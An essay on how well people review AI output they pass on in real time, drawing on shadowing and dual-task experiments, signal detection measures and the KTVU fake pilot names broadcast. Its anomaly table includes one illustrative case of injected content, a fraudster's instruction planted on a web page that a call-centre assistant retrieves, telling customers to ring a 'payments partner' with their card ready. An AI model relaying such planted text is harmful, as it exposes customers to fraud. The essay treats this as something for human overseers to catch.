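# Human review of AI output passed on in real time

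## Passing words on and reviewing them

Live assistance is AI that supplies words or facts to a person during a conversation, call, speech or broadcast, for use within seconds. The person hears or reads the words and then speaks or sends them, usually while also doing something else, such as following a customer's story. Because the words reach the audience through this person, they could act as a safeguard. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final protection against the risks of AI systems. They also warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. In live assistance, people's ability to prevent harm depends on how likely they are to catch a wrong, odd or planted statement before they pass it on.

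### The KTVU broadcast

People passed on words from others without checking them long before AI. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed at San Francisco International Airport. Six days later, on the noon news of the Oakland television station KTVU, the anchor Tori Campbell announced that the station had learned the names of the four pilots. She read the names from a teleprompter while they appeared on screen. They were fake names that, when read aloud, sounded like crude jokes mocking Asians.

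Several people handled the names before KTVU aired them. WRVO's *Heads Roll At TV Station That Broadcast Bogus Pilots Names* (2013) cites two San Francisco Chronicle columnists, who relied on unnamed sources. They reported that the names had been online for at least two days and that an expert who had helped the station before emailed them in. A KTVU reporter then phoned the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air accidents, and a summer intern there confirmed the names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV station, NTSB apologize in prank Asiana pilot names* (2013). The intern had no authority to do so, since the agency does not confirm the names of crew members. KTVU published a list of its mistakes, which the trade journalist John Eggerton reported in *KTVU, NTSB Apologize For Pilot Names SNAFU*: nobody at the station had read the names aloud beforehand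 or asked the person on the phone for their position, and the newsroom had rushed the item to air.

Everyone in this chain could assume the person before them had checked the names. The email came from a known expert, the confirmation from a federal agency and the script from the newsroom. According to the station, nobody at KTVU sounded out the names before the broadcast, in which Campbell read all four. The broadcast does not show whether she noticed nothing wrong, noticed too late, or noticed but did not feel free to stop. The blame fell on others rather than Campbell, as three producers lost their jobs, one of them for tweeting about the blunder, and the safety board dismissed the intern. Two officers of the Asian American Journalists Association wrote that the anchor was as much a victim as the viewers.

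### Three settings

Live assistance puts many more people in roughly the anchor's position. *LlamaPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype earpiece assistant that follows a conversation and whispers one to three words, such as a forgotten name, when a model predicts that the wearer needs them.

In call centres, the AI's output appears on the agent's screen. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 agents at a Chinese power-grid company. The company's software transcribes the caller with a delay of about a second, drafts text that it keeps revising during the call, and fills in parts of the forms. The agents found it useful but spent a good deal of effort correcting it. It broke phone numbers into pieces and confused words that sound alike, and a team leader said that accepting its default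 suggestions without checking would produce many errors. When one agent's headset failed mid-call, he could speak but not hear, so he read the customer's words off the live transcript and answered normally. During that time, he could not check the transcript against the customer's voice.

A simultaneous interpreter translates aloud while the speaker is still talking. A display in the booth may show captions of the speech or only its terms, names and numbers. *The interpreter as developer* (Zhao, 2026), a conference interpreter's account of building such a display, puts the interpreter's lag behind the speaker at one to three seconds. Help that arrives after the interpreter has committed to a phrase is useless for that phrase. Captions that are repeatedly revised are also a nuisance, because reading them takes attention away from interpreting.

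These settings differ a lot in what the person can check the AI's output against. The interpreter still hears the original speech. The call agent can usually hear the caller and has a database, but may not have time to open it. The earpiece wearer who has forgotten a name may only be able to judge whether the whispered name sounds right.

### Relay and reviewer

A relay is a person who passes on supplied words without judging them independently. A reviewer judges the words against some standard and can stop or change them before they take effect. To review words, a person has to take them in, judge them, decide before the moment for speaking or sending has passed, and be free to stop them. If any of these is missing, the person is a relay for that item, whatever their job title. For example, the same call agent can review an address and relay a price ten seconds later.

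These steps are close to the loop that Gaube and colleagues describe for oversight in general, in which a person monitors, assesses risk, decides, and intervenes. Their conditions for success include timely cues that the person can notice and interpret, the authority and willingness to act, and a feasible intervention. In their account, one person can be both user and overseer, like a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool and corrects its reports. Live assistance nearly always combines the two roles, since the person who is supposed to check the words is also the one speaking.

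People need a standard to judge an assistant's output, and they often turn to the assistant because they lack one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the same irony in AI oversight generally, where organisations adopt a system because they expect it to outperform human experts and then appoint those experts to oversee it.

Authority is the easiest step to establish, but it doesn't show that the other steps have been met. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) classes interpreting with captions as human interpreting because the interpreter keeps the authority to decide whether or not captions are on the screen. That classification is sensible, but an interpreter with full authority and one second left may still repeat a wrong number. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human involvement "effective" only if it tangibly improves outcomes.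 Working conditions can also discourage people from using their authority. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output, and an agent with a queue of callers may have permission to stop and check but little practical freedom to do so.

The KTVU newsroom had time for a phone call and could have dropped the item, but it didn't recognize the joke because the names were read silently. Campbell could hear the names, but she had only moments to react, and the audience could already see the graphic.

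### Five kinds of anomaly

The difficulty of judging the supplied words depends on what is wrong with them. An anomaly is anything in those words that the person should not pass on. Suppose a customer who has moved out of a flat rings their electricity company to ask when a refund will arrive. The right answer is "within 14 days". The table gives five invented lines that the agent's screen might show instead.

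| Kind of anomaly | Line on the screen | What the agent needs in order to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled form | "Your refnud wil arive wihtin 14 dasy." | A look at the words |
| Nonsense | "Your refund will boil the staircase within 14 days." | The meaning of the sentence |
| Fluent but irrelevant | "We trim the trees near our power lines every spring." | The thread of the conversation |
| Plausible but false | "Your refund will arrive within 40 days." | The correct figure |
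| Planted text that fits the context | "To release the refund, ring our payments partner and have your card ready." | The company's real refund procedure |

The line about the payments partner is injected content, meaning an anomaly that a third party put there on purpose. Here a fraudster left it on a web page that the assistant searched. To the agent it may look just like an honest mistake about procedure, but a fraudster can word it to suit the conversation, whereas an accidental error would do so only by chance.

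Each row of the table requires more knowledge from the agent, and real systems often produce errors like those in the most demanding rows. For *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) ran an open-source speech recogniser on recordings of 13 young British men with non-standard accents. They checked the transcripts by hand and found 1,341 errors, around 10% of the content. Of these, 59% were substitutions, where the system wrote something other than what the speaker said. About half of the substitutions made no sense in context, as when "You support Leicester" became "You sport less time". The rest made sense, and 26.5% of all substitutions read well, sounded like the original and changed its meaning. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". Zhao saw a similar error in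 test replays in the booth, when software that cut sentences at fixed intervals turned a dependent clause into a full assertion.

People miss errors like these even when checking is their only task. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrongly transcribed place names and pronouns. The linguists themselves missed several errors in their early rounds of review, even though they had phonetic training and several drafts in which to find them.

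### Counting what a person catches

Describing how well somebody reviews takes three numbers: the hit rate (the share of anomalies the person detects), the false-alarm rate (the share of sound items the person flags), and prevalence (the share of all items that are anomalous). In the invented counts below, three call agents each receive 1,000 lines from an assistant and flag 12 anomalies.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
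|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies among the 1,000 lines | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Anomalies flagged | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Sound lines flagged | 49 | 8 | 588 |
| Prevalence | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Hit rate | 60% | 6% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% | 60% |
| Anomalies passed on | 8 | 188 | 8 |

Agent B let 188 anomalies through. Agent C stopped as many as Agent A, but did so by flagging 60% of all items, good and bad, and flagging the same share at random would work just as well. A manager who knew only that each agent had flagged 12 errors would miss these differences and rate the three alike.

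Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions that rest on noisy evidence, separates two things that these counts mix together. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell anomalies from sound lines. Response bias is how readily the person flags anything at all. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, converts the two rates into standard-deviation units on a normal curve, written z, and subtracts one from the other:

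d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Agent A scores about 1.9, Agent B about 0.8 and Agent C zero. The article on the theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows how the percentage of correct answers can mislead. One person in a memory test has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and another has rates of 98% and 50%. With equal numbers of old and new items, the first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both. Their accuracy differs because the second person is more willing to call an item old.

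Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the distinction to people who oversee AI. An overseer may be unable to detect an error, or may suspect one and still not report it. Training in the subject might help overseers detect errors but do little to make them report the ones they suspect.

Live work probably discourages people from flagging, since every flag means a pause. Of Agent A's 61 flags, 12 were right, about one in five. If prevalence fell to two anomalies in 1,000 lines and A's two rates stayed the same, only about one flag in forty would be right, and an agent who kept interrupting customers might well stop flagging. Scoring by plain accuracy would reward stopping, because a pure relay who flags nothing handles 98% of Agent A's lines correctly, against 94% for Agent A. A test made up entirely of faulty lines misleads in the other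 direction, because a person who flags everything gets full marks.

### Where the evidence comes from

Several lines of research bear on these numbers, but each leaves out part of the live task. In shadowing experiments, people repeat speech aloud, word for word, while still hearing it. These experiments can show whether a faulty word gets past someone who is talking, but the participants are told to repeat what they hear and aren't free to refuse. Dual-task experiments measure how much performance on one task drops when people do another at the same time, but the size of the drop in a laboratory may not carry over to a sales call. Simultaneous interpreting shows what trained professionals manage within a lag of a few seconds, but interpreters can hear the original speech, while an agent reading out a suggested answer has no original to compare it with. Studies of people reviewing AI output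 can yield hit rates and false-alarm rates for real machine errors, but a reviewer who can reread a page in silence has an easier job than one who is speaking. Experiments in which people speak an AI's words in conversation come closest to the setting, but they may measure other things. Chen and colleagues, for example, recorded how accurately and quickly earpiece wearers answered questions and how disruptive they found the help, which leaves open how often a wearer would catch a wrong suggestion.

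## What people notice while repeating speech

Shadowing is as close as any laboratory task to the relay's job, because the person repeats someone else's words while hearing the next ones. *Shadowing* (Meli, 2020) describes how psychologists used the task in the 1950s to study how people split their attention between two messages. Interpreting schools later adopted it to help students get used to listening and talking at once, and researchers have since had people voice a chatbot's replies in the same way.

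Interpreters disagree about whether repeating speech is a useful exercise. Meli quotes two eminent trainers, Danica Seleskovitch and Marianne Lederer, who thought it the exact opposite of interpreting. Part of the dispute is whether people who repeat speech also analyse it. This matters for live assistance, because a speaker who takes in only the sounds cannot catch a false statement.

### From ear to mouth in a quarter of a second

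In a typical experiment, a participant listens to a recording through headphones and starts repeating each sentence before it ends. The experimenter records both voices and measures the lag for each word, from when it starts in the recording to when the participant starts saying it. Most people trail the recording by half a second or more, which is a word or two at an ordinary speaking rate. A few people, known as close shadowers, trail it by only about a quarter of a second, roughly the length of a syllable, so they often start saying a word before they have heard the end of it.

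In *Linguistic Structure and Speech Shadowing at Very Short Latencies*, Marslen-Wilson (1973) found that people repeating speech only a quarter of a second behind the speaker were working out what the sentence meant as they repeated it. When these close shadowers added or changed a word, the new word nearly always suited the grammar and sense of the sentence up to that point, as it did for the slower, distant shadowers. If they had simply been parroting sounds, their mistakes should have been mistakes of sound, such as slurred or missing syllables.

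They also recognised words from very little sound. *Functional parallelism in spoken word-recognition* (Marslen-Wilson, 1987) brought together response times from shadowing and from tasks in which listeners react as soon as they hear a given word. For short content words in ordinary sentences, people typically responded 250 to 275 milliseconds after the word began. Producing the response takes perhaps 50 to 75 milliseconds, so they must recognise the word after about 200. By then they may have heard only its first two speech sounds. Those fit an average of more than 40 words in a 20,000-word dictionary of American English, so the rest of the sentence has to narrow the choice. François Grosjean found the same thing by playing people longer and longer fragments of a word. They needed to hear 199 milliseconds of the word in a sentence, but 333 milliseconds of the same recording on its own.

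The psychologist Kenneth Forster objected that anyone who responds before the end of a word must be guessing. Marslen-Wilson replied that this assumes a particular theory of perception, since normal hearing may itself consist of combining partial sound with context. On either view, someone who passes on a word this early commits to it before hearing all of it.

### Two messages at once

The engineer Colin Cherry made shadowing famous with *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech, with One and with Two Ears* (1953). Participants heard a different message in each ear and shadowed one of them, repeating it accurately but in a flat voice. Cherry remarked that they might have very little idea what the message was about, particularly if the subject was difficult. They knew even less about the other message. They could tell that it was speech, and they noticed when a man's voice changed to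 a woman's or when a pure tone replaced the speech. But they couldn't report any phrases from it, and they didn't notice when it changed from English to German.

Cherry's remark about the shadowed message concerns what participants could say about it afterwards. People can understand a sentence as they say it and forget it moments later, so the remark doesn't show that participants were only relaying sounds. There is also direct evidence that people use more than the sounds when they shadow speech. In Moray and Taylor's (1958) *The Effect of Redundancy in Shadowing One of Two Dichotic Messages*, people shadowed passages that resembled English to different degrees while ordinary prose played in the other ear. They made fewer mistakes and omissions the closer a passage came to normal English. The resemblance would not have helped them if they had only been copying sounds.

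Anne Treisman then tested what happens when a message moves from one ear to the other. In *Contextual Cues in Selective Listening* (1960), the two messages swapped ears partway through, and participants were supposed to keep shadowing the same ear. Suppose the left ear hears "She poured the tea into a" followed by "fall in the price of steel", and the right ear hears "china cup" at the swap. A person shadowing the left ear might say "She poured the tea into a china" before returning to the words in that ear. Treisman's participants usually kept to the correct ear, but they sometimes said a word or two from the other one, more often when the context made those words likely.

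These slips count as anomalies for live assistance, since the speaker said words they were not supposed to pass on. The words got through because they continued the sentence. Treisman's participants were trying to ignore the other ear, so telling someone to pay attention to one source does not guarantee that they will repeat only its words.

Researchers have disagreed about how much of an ignored message people take in. In *Selective attention*, Wilding and Farrell had people repeat aloud a passage as they heard it in the right ear, and tap whenever they heard a target in the left. One group listened for a sound that could be either of two words, such as "I" and "eye", and the other for only one of those words. The second group did better, although telling the two words apart requires some grasp of the surrounding sentence. They concluded that these listeners had access to context from the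 left ear, but an earlier experiment by Wilding and a colleague had found the opposite result.

A competing voice also makes shadowing harder. Eranović (2022), in *Speech in Noise*, tested shadowing against several kinds of interference, including a single English speaker, a single Mandarin speaker, a group of Greek speakers and construction noise. Background speech that the participants could understand disrupted shadowing the most. A call agent who hears a prompt in one ear and a customer in the other faces the same kind of interference, but can't ignore the customer.

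### Mispronounced words

To test whether people notice faults in what they repeat, researchers put faults into the shadowed message. In *Sentence Perception as an Interactive Parallel Process* (1975), Marslen-Wilson changed one syllable in three-syllable words to make nonsense words, such as "tomorrane" for "tomorrow". Some of the original words fit their sentences, while others would have made the sentence senseless or ungrammatical even if pronounced correctly.

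Shadowers, including close ones, often restored faulty words, meaning they said the correct or expected word instead of the one they heard. They did this mostly when the word fit its sentence and the fault came after the first syllable, and much less often when either condition was missing.

Marslen-Wilson and Welsh used subtler faults in *Processing Interactions and Lexical Access during Word Recognition in Continuous Speech* (1978), changing a single consonant either early or late in a word. Phoneticians describe consonants by distinctive features, such as voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate) and place of articulation (where in the mouth the speaker blocks the air). "B" and "p", for example, differ only in voicing. Some replacements differed from the original consonant in one feature and others in several.

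Shadowers fluently restored about half of the altered words. They did so most often when the change was slight, when it came late in the word and when the context made the word likely. They tended to repeat the error exactly as they heard it when the change was larger and the context did not make the word predictable. Because the restorations were fluent, it seems unlikely that people were noticing an error, working out the intended word and then correcting it.

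The position of the fault matters because people often recognise a word before it ends. Marslen-Wilson's 1987 article gives the example of "trespass", which a listener can identify in isolation at the "p", where it differs from "tress" and "trestle", and even earlier in a helpful sentence. A wrong sound in the last syllable therefore comes after the listener has identified the word, whereas one at the beginning interferes with identifying it.

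The kind of fault matters too. Bond and Small, in *Voicing, Vowel, and Stress Mispronunciations in Continuous Speech* (1983), had people shadow speech containing those three kinds of fault and found that the outcome depended on which kind it was. Experiments on detection give an idea of how large such differences can be. Cole, Jakimik and Cooper (1978), in *Perceptibility of phonetic features in fluent speech*, measured how often listeners detected particular changes of consonant:

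| Change at the start of a word | Example | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Voicing of a fricative (a hissing consonant such as "f" or "v") | "voice" to "foice" | about 38% |
| Voicing of a stop (a consonant such as "b" or "p" that briefly blocks the air) | "boy" to "poy" | about 70% |
| Place of articulation of a stop before a stressed vowel | "baby" to "daby" | 80% to 90% |

Listeners detected changes to both place of articulation and voicing, as in "taby", about as often as changes to place alone. In one-syllable words, they caught a fault about twice as often at the beginning as at the end.

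Marslen-Wilson reports a lower detection rate from an earlier experiment by Cole. Listeners missed more than 70% of one-feature changes in words within sentences, although they readily detected the same changes in isolated syllables. The two sets of results show that the detection rate for mispronunciations depends on which feature changes and where the change falls. They probably also overestimate how many errors a live speaker would notice, because the listeners were trying to detect faults and did not also have to repeat the words.

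When people restore a word, they may be repairing what they hear as well as what they say. Warren and Sherman (1974), in *Phonemic restorations based on subsequent context*, replaced a speech sound in a recorded sentence with a noise. Listeners believed they heard the missing sound clearly, and they misjudged where in the sentence the noise had occurred. The speaker had deliberately mispronounced the sound in the original recording, so the neighbouring sounds carried no trace of the correct one, and at least some of the context needed to identify it came later in the sentence. The experiment makes it plausible that shadowers don't hear the faults they restore, but it doesn't prove it, because a noise could have covered the missing sound, whereas a mispronounced consonant is audible.

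### Clear words in the wrong place

Context has much less power over words that are clear. Marslen-Wilson and colleagues asked people to respond as soon as they heard a target word, such as "guitar", in sentences where it made more or less sense. Marslen-Wilson reports what happened as the sentences got stranger:

| Sentence | Effect on the response to "guitar" |
|---|---|
| "John buried the guitar" | 27 milliseconds slower than in a normal sentence |
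| "John drank the guitar" | a further 22 milliseconds slower, but still well under 300 in total |
| "John slept the guitar" | 320 milliseconds in total |

People made almost no errors when the sentence described someone drinking a guitar, and few when it described someone sleeping one. Knowing which word to listen for must have helped them, but in everyday life, too, people have no trouble hearing a ridiculous word if the speaker pronounces it properly. Marslen-Wilson concluded that context can help listeners identify an unclear word but cannot override a clear one.

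A relay who hears an unexpected but correct name will probably not replace it with a more familiar one. This helps accuracy, but it is less helpful for safety. If an agent clearly hears "Your refund will boil the staircase within 14 days", word recognition will not turn "boil the staircase" into "arrive". The agent has to notice that the sentence is absurd and decide not to say it.

The slower responses to strange sentences show that people were sensitive to the strangeness within a fraction of a second. But a delay of 50 milliseconds is far too short for an audience to notice, and it doesn't show whether the listener was aware of anything odd. Participants in that experiment had to respond to the word "guitar" whether or not the sentence made sense.

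People can also detect faulty words quickly when that is their task. In other experiments that Marslen-Wilson describes, listeners had to tell real words from invented ones such as "trenker". No English word begins with "trenk", so "trenker" stops being a possible word at the "k". Listeners took about 450 milliseconds to decide, measured from the last sound that could still belong to a real word, regardless of how long the invented word was or where it stopped being a possible word. A close shadower would have begun saying the word by then. The listeners also heard each item on its own, without a sentence to suggest what the speaker had meant to say.

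### Repeated, restored or noticed

A hopeful reading of these experiments is that shadowers understand what they repeat, so they have what they need to judge it. Their mistakes fit the sentence, they repeat normal English better than jumbled words, and even the fastest shadowers use context. People who follow the meaning that closely might be expected to notice when it goes wrong.

On the other reading, people who follow the sense of a sentence correct its faults without noticing them. The experiments on altered words favour this view, at least for slight mispronunciations. People restored the original word fluently more often when the sentence made sense than when it didn't. If following the sense had helped them notice the faults, sensible sentences should have led to more hesitations and corrections instead. In Marslen-Wilson's account, the process that makes sense of speech is "only peripherally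 concerned with identifying word-forms", since its main purpose is to work out what the speaker means. Somebody who has understood "tomorrow" therefore has little reason to dwell on hearing "tomorrane".

The second reading is harder to apply to anomalies of meaning. Context didn't repair the drunk guitar, and listeners took slightly longer over it, so some trace of the problem remained. This doesn't show whether a shadower would become aware of the problem and act on it. The shadowing experiments recorded mainly what people said, which is a poor guide to what they noticed.

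Imagine that a synthetic voice tells a call agent, "Your refunt will arrive within 14 days." The agent's words and the agent's awareness can come apart in the following ways:

| Outcome | What the customer hears | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats the fault | "Your refunt will arrive within 14 days." | Perhaps nothing, or perhaps that the word was wrong |
| The agent restores the word | "Your refund will arrive within 14 days." | Probably nothing |
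| The agent notices the fault | Whatever the agent decides to say, if there is still time to decide | That the word was wrong |

Shadowers are told to repeat what they hear, so an exact repetition of a mispronounced word is ambiguous. A participant who says "tomorrane" may have missed the fault, or may have noticed it and followed the instructions. To tell the difference, an experimenter would need a second response, such as a button for reporting faults, and would also have to count how often people pressed it for correctly pronounced words. Shadowing errors alone therefore can't give the hit and false-alarm rates needed to assess a reviewer.

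When an agent restores a garbled word without noticing, it counts as a success if the aim is to keep garbled words from the customer, but as a miss if the aim is to detect anomalies. Suppose a faulty audio connection garbles 30 words during a shift and the agent restores 15 of them without noticing. The customers are better off, but the agent has at most 15 faults from which to learn that the connection is unreliable, and may trust the system too much as a result.

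The repair can also go wrong, because people restore the word they expect, which isn't always the right one. Only one word is likely for "refunt", but when the ending of a number is garbled, "fourteen" and "forty" may both fit the sentence. An agent who is used to telling customers "fourteen" may say it when the system's output was "forty". This corrects the system by luck if the company's 14-day rule applies, but introduces an error if this customer's case is an exception, and the agent may not notice the change in either case.

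A fluent false statement contains no word that needs this kind of repair. If an AI wrongly says "Your refund will arrive within 40 days", every word is still real, clear and suited to the sentence. The experiments on altered words didn't test statements like this, but their results give no reason to expect that repeating one would reveal the error. The agent may understand the sentence perfectly and repeat it correctly. To catch the error, the agent has to know the correct figure, recall it and compare it with 40 before it is time to speak.

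## How speaking impairs understanding

An agent has to check a figure such as "40 days" while dealing with the customer. Psychologists call the drop in performance from doing two tasks at once a dual-task cost. Whether a better-designed assistant could reduce it depends on why it occurs.

### One queue or separate pools

The psychologist Harold Pashler explained the struggle as a queue, drawing on an effect called the psychological refractory period. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and presses a key to show whether it was high or low. Moments later a letter appears, and the person names it. The sooner the letter follows the tone, the longer the person takes to name it, even though the two tasks use different senses and different kinds of response. On Pashler's account, people can take in the letter while they press the key, but they can choose only one response at a time, so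 the second has to wait. Recalling a fact seems to need the same central stage of processing as choosing a response.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent needs 300 milliseconds to choose a reply to a customer. A prompt that takes 400 milliseconds to judge arrives 100 milliseconds after the agent starts choosing. With nothing else to decide, the agent would finish judging the prompt at 500 milliseconds. If judging has to wait until the reply is chosen, it starts at 300 and ends at 700. On this account, speaking impairs understanding when the agent has to choose words and judge a prompt at the same time, and moving the mouth adds little interference. Someone reading out a script makes few choices, so they should be better able to judge the prompt than someone composing a reply. Whether the prompt is heard or read should also matter little.

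Christopher Wickens, who studied pilots and other operators, proposed that people have several pools of mental resources. Seeing and hearing use different pools. So do verbal and spatial thinking, and so do taking in information and responding to it. Two tasks interfere most when they need the same pools, which is why most people can talk while driving but not while reading. Kilian Seeber, an interpreting researcher, applied this model to simultaneous interpreting by estimating how much each part of the job demands and how badly the parts conflict. Meli draws on that work to compare interpreting with shadowing. If Wickens is right, speaking should interfere badly with judging words, because both are verbal. Even reciting a script should interfere, and a speaker should find a whispered prompt harder to take in than a written one.

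It is hard to find a result that only one of these accounts can explain. Salthouse gave people pairs of tasks and found more interference when both were verbal or both spatial than when there was one of each. The pattern stayed the same when the particular tasks changed, and Salthouse concluded that limited central capacity was the more likely cause, although the interference also seems to support separate pools.

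Practice complicates both accounts. *Dividing attention without alternation or automaticity* notes that the losses usually appear when people are new to the tasks, and cites several experiments in which long practice greatly reduced them. An interpreter with ten years of experience may therefore lose much less understanding while speaking than a student in a laboratory or an agent in the first week with a new assistant.

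### Prompts in the ear and on the screen

The accounts differ most clearly over whether to use an earpiece or a screen, and one experiment comes close to testing this choice. Rollins and Thibadeau (1973), in *The effects of auditory shadowing on recognition of information received visually*, played 64 students a passage from the US Articles of Confederation in one ear while giving them 24 other items to remember, one every 2.6 seconds. One group heard the items as words in the other ear. The other groups saw printed words, pictures of common objects, or drawings of made-up creatures that were hard to name. Each student shadowed the passage (repeated it aloud as it played) during one list and only heard it during another, then tried to pick out the items from a mixed set.

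| Items to remember | Hit rate without shadowing | Hit rate while shadowing | d′ without shadowing | d′ while shadowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard words | 80% | 37% | 2.39 | 0.44 |
| Printed words | 78% | 56% | 2.14 | 1.14 |
| Common objects | 93% | 70% | 3.38 | 2.05 |
| Made-up creatures | 54% | 42% | 1.12 | 0.77 |

Shadowing nearly eliminated memory for the heard words and cut sensitivity to the printed words by about half. The small drop for the creatures was not statistically reliable, but students remembered the creatures poorly even when silent, so their scores had less room to fall. Rollins and Thibadeau took the results as evidence for separate visual and verbal systems that can work in parallel.

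The queue could still explain this result, because each printed word stayed on the screen for a full second and a student could get to it once the queue cleared, whereas a spoken word was gone by then. Both explanations favour showing an assistant's output as text rather than speaking it, so the choice between them hardly matters for design. But text does not remove the problem. Students who were talking took in far fewer printed words than students who were not, even though they had been told to concentrate on remembering those words.

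### Losing the thread of a story

People often keep words in mind by repeating them silently. In a well-known model of short-term memory by the British psychologist Alan Baddeley, the sounds of words fade after about two seconds unless a person refreshes them this way. Talking aloud interferes with this repetition. Psychologists use this effect in a technique called articulatory suppression, in which participants repeat something irrelevant while they listen or read.

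Most of the early experiments used lists of words. Christoffels (2004), in *Cognitive studies in simultaneous interpreting*, used stories, which are closer to what an agent or interpreter has to follow. Thirty Dutch students listened to six stories, each about 85 words and half a minute long. They listened in silence, while repeating the syllable "de", or while repeating the Dutch for "dog, cat, mouse". Half of the stories had their sentences in a scrambled order. When the students had been speaking, they continued for 20 seconds after the story ended. They then wrote down as much of the story as they could, word for word.

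| While listening | Recall of coherent stories | Recall of scrambled stories |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 64% | 49% |
| Repeating "de" | 57% | 46% |
| Repeating three words | 49% | 44% |

Each step down was statistically reliable for the coherent stories, but none was for the scrambled ones. In silence, having the sentences in the right order gave students an advantage of 15 percentage points. With three words to repeat, the advantage was only five points, which could have been chance. Talking seems mainly to have reduced the help that students normally get from a connected story.

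Christoffels suggests that listeners need to hold a sentence in memory briefly to fit it into the story, and that talking prevents this. If so, talking should harm understanding as well as memory, though the experiment did not test understanding separately. The students may have understood each story and then forgotten its wording during the extra 20 seconds of talking. It is also unclear why repeating three words harmed memory more than repeating one syllable. The meanings of the words may have interfered, or cycling through three words may take more effort.

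What people say in live work, such as in a call centre, is more varied and meaningful than repeating "dog, cat, mouse", and on this evidence it should interfere more. In a second experiment, the same students, who had never interpreted before, tried to interpret a four-minute English talk into Dutch. Those who had remembered more while repeating the three words tended to interpret better (a correlation of 0.38), whereas recall after silent listening was only weakly and unreliably related to interpreting. Christoffels also cites work by Presentación Padilla, Teresa Bajo and colleagues in which professional interpreters, unlike students and other people, remembered as many words while talking as in silence. This could be due to training, or to the kind of person who stays in the job.

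### Recall after shadowing and interpreting

David Gerver (1974) tested trainee interpreters' comprehension and memory after they listened to French passages, shadowed them, or interpreted them into English. The trainees understood and remembered most after listening, less after interpreting and least after shadowing.

Lambert (1983), in *Recall and recognition among conference interpreters*, repeated the comparison with eight professionals and eight trainees. The study also included consecutive interpreting, in which the interpreter listens in silence, takes notes and translates after the speaker finishes. Each person was given four French passages of about 300 words, one per task, then recalled the content in English and answered multiple-choice and similar questions in French.

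| Task | Ideas recalled | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | 45% | 74% |
| Shadowing | 30% | 66% |
| Simultaneous interpreting | 37% | 68% |
| Consecutive interpreting | 45% | 69% |

The interpreters recalled a third less after shadowing than after listening, a reliable difference. Recall after simultaneous interpreting fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. The professionals recalled no more than the trainees.

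People remember more of a passage after translating it than after repeating it, even though translating is harder. Lambert had predicted this from the theory that people remember material better the more they work on its meaning. An interpreter has to decide what a sentence means to translate it, whereas a shadower can repeat it with less attention to meaning. Lambert's instructions probably widened the gap, because the shadowers had to repeat the sounds at once, without waiting for the end of a phrase or even a word. The interpreters had also already put the passage into English before they had to recall it in English.

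A McGill University thesis, however, concluded that there was no sign of interpreting interfering with comprehension. In *Component Processes of Simultaneous Interpreting*, Dillinger (1989) tested eight conference interpreters, who averaged 3,830 hours of interpreting experience, and 16 bilingual students who had never interpreted. They heard a story and an explanation of a procedure, both about brain scanners, at 145 words a minute. Some of the students interpreted the texts from English into French, while the others only listened. Overall, the students who interpreted recalled as much as those who listened, though the listeners remembered the first episode of the story better and the students who interpreted remembered the last episode better. The professionals interpreted more accurately than the students but remembered no more.

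Lambert's and Dillinger's results conflict less than they seem to. Neither found a reliable difference between listening and simultaneous interpreting, and Dillinger did not test shadowing (plain repetition), where Lambert found the clear loss. Dillinger also compared different people in small groups, and so could easily have missed a moderate loss. Christoffels lists several other experiments in which people remembered less after interpreting than after listening. Interpreting probably does cause some loss, but the evidence is much firmer for shadowing.

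In live assistance, an agent who reads out a suggested answer is doing something closer to shadowing than to interpreting. An agent who rewords the suggestion has to work out what it means first, so might understand it better, although none of these experiments tested rewording within one language.

Recall is an indirect measure of checking, because people may forget a mistake they noticed or remember a false statement they never doubted.

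### Spotting errors while talking

Baddeley, Eldridge and Lewis (1981) measured error detection directly, and Baddeley summarised the results in Visible Language's *Psychological Processes in Reading* (1984). Participants silently read passages from a travel book and looked for pairs of neighbouring words that had been swapped, as in "he very was rich". Each passage contained five such errors. In one condition they said "the" three or four times a second as they read. In another they tapped a pencil at the same rate, to test whether any extra task would do the same harm.

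| While reading | Errors missed out of 5 | Hit rate | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.54 | 69% | 68.0 seconds |
| Saying "the" | 2.40 | 52% | 69.2 seconds |
| Tapping | 1.64 | 67% | 68.4 seconds |

Saying "the" over and over raised the number of missed errors by more than half, while tapping made no reliable difference. Repeating a word requires hardly any decisions, so this result fits separate pools better than a single queue. False alarms barely changed, so the talkers had become worse at telling errors from sound text, rather than just less willing to report them. Slowing down would have given them some warning that checking had become harder, but they read at the same speed as before and gave no sign of having noticed.

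The result applies most directly to an agent who is still saying one sentence while reading the next. It applies less well to someone reading the faulty sentence itself aloud, because that person is saying the words that need checking. In related experiments, talking did not measurably impair understanding of short, simple sentences, on which people made few mistakes anyway, but it markedly reduced accuracy on harder comprehension tasks. Talking may therefore interfere much less with understanding a three-word prompt on a screen than a paragraph about refund policy.

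People can judge how written words sound while they are talking. Baddeley and a colleague found that participants who were talking could tell that "ocean" rhymes with "oshun" about as well as silent ones, and no more slowly. Norris, Butterfield and colleagues (2018), in *Phonological recoding under articulatory suppression*, made the task harder by having people memorise lists of written words while watching for rhymes or words that sound alike. Those who were talking still did far better than chance, though they raised more false alarms. A newsreader who is speaking one line can presumably still hear in her head how the names in the next line sound, if she looks that far ahead.

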